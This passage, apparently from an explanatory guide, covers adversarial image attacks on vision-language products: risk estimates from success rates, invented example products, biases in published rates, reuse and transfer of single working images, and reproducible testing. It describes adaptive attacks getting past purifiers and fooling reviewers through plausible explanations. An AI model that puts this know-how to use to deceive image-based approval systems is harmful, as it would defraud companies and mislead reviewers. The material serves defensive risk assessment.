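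A human reviewer who reads only the model's explanation would probably approve many of the images that fool the model. In Qian's full-access test, GPT-4 rated how well each explanation supported the false verdict, and 87.6% of the successful cases scored at least 4 out of 5. Reviewers might catch more of these images by examining the photographs themselves, but that takes longer, and companies often use a model to avoid that work.

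Model updates can raise or lower the risk, as M-Attack's results on older and newer GPT and Claude models show. A company can run a fixed set of adversarial images through its product after every change. If the images succeed more often, the product has become more vulnerable. A drop in success may only mean that those particular images have stopped working, so the company needs new ones to find out whether the product is safer.

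### A chain from success rate to harm

These steps can be combined in a rough estimate:

expected harmful events = A × p × r × h

- A is the number of attempts in a given period.
- p is the success rate on the model itself.
- r is the share of those successes that survive the product's preprocessing.
- h is the share of surviving errors that cause harm despite filters and reviewers.

The two products below have invented values. The first sorts holiday photographs into albums. The second approves refunds from photographs of damaged goods.

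| | Album sorter | Refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the model (p) | 80% | 3% |
| Survives preprocessing (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Errors that cause harm (h) | 0.1% | 20% |
| Attempts per year (A) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected harmful events per year | 0.04 | 30 |

The attack on the album sorter succeeds about 27 times as often, but the expected number of harmful events is 750 times as high for the refund service, because almost nobody has a reason to attack the album sorter and a misfiled photograph rarely hurts anyone. To compare the products in money, the owner would also multiply each expected number by the average cost of an event, which would widen the gap.

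The number of attempts and the share of errors that cause harm, h, are usually the hardest to estimate. If h could be anything from 1% to 20%, the refund service faces between 1.5 and 30 events a year. Testing another 2,000 images to estimate p more precisely would barely narrow that range. The owner would learn more by following a few dozen wrong approvals through the company's process to see how many end in a payment.

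The value of r depends on the attacker as well as the product. In the purifier tests, DiffPure let through 6.0% of ordinary attacks and 63.6% of adaptive ones, so the type of attack can change the final estimate by a factor of about ten. Taking p from one paper and r from another is also risky, because the images that succeed on a bare model may be unusually easy or hard to disrupt. It is better to measure p × r directly by sending images through a test copy of the whole product.

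The formula gives the correct average number of events even if attempts are related, as long as p, r and h describe the attempts that attackers actually make. But when attempts are related, the formula for independent attempts can badly overstate the chance of at least one event.

### Why published rates can mislead in both directions

Some common choices make the threat look larger than it is. One is lenient scoring, such as the 54% on GPT-4o, which includes answers that name both objects. Another is using a perturbation budget of 16/255 when a shopper or reviewer will see the picture. If people notice something wrong with half of the successful images, the useful success rate may be only half the published one. Counting errors that the system would have made anyway can also inflate the rate, especially for services that get only half of clean pictures right.

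Other choices understate what a determined attacker could do. An average over 1,000 random pairs includes many that an attacker would never use, because the attacker can pick the source photograph and target that work best. Trying each picture only once leaves out the gain from repeated attempts. Most tests also run a fixed public attack not adapted to the product, and some use only undefended surrogates, which can understate the damage to a defended classifier.

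These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. For the shopping assistant, a lenient 80% is probably too high, because the picture has to look normal and the seller may get only one chance. A strict 5% may be far too low for a service that lets anyone upload thousands of pictures privately and see the answers. Which errors matter depends on the threat model, so the tester should correct the rate for the product in question instead of lowering it by a standard amount.

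### When one success matters more than the rate

A success rate estimates how likely an attack is to work on a new picture chosen at random, but attackers can reuse a picture that works. In an invented example, an attack works on 2% of pictures. An attacker tries 200 of them on a private account, finds four that succeed, and posts the most reliable one where 10,000 people will ask an assistant about it. The risk to those people depends on how often that particular picture works, which could be close to 100% of the time.

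Some attacks make reuse even easier. Xu and colleagues invite readers to screenshot a picture carrying their universal perturbation and try it on real services. Nie and colleagues show a single altered image that led six commercial models to describe the same market scene, both in captions and in answers to questions. Neither example gives a transfer rate, but each shows that one image can work on different systems.

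A success must be reproducible to support this conclusion. A chatbot's answers vary, so it may misdescribe an altered picture once and might have made the same mistake on the original. The tester should submit the clean and altered pictures at least 20 times each, in new conversations and with several wordings of the question. If the altered picture succeeds 20 times out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate under those conditions is 84% to 100%. If the clean picture never produces the same answer, the perturbation is almost certainly the cause.

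The tester should then save the exact image file, the questions, all the answers, the dates and any version number the service shows. The company needs these to reproduce the fault and to check whether a later change has fixed it. A fix for one image may leave thousands of others still able to fool the system, so the company should also test new images from the same attack before it closes the case.
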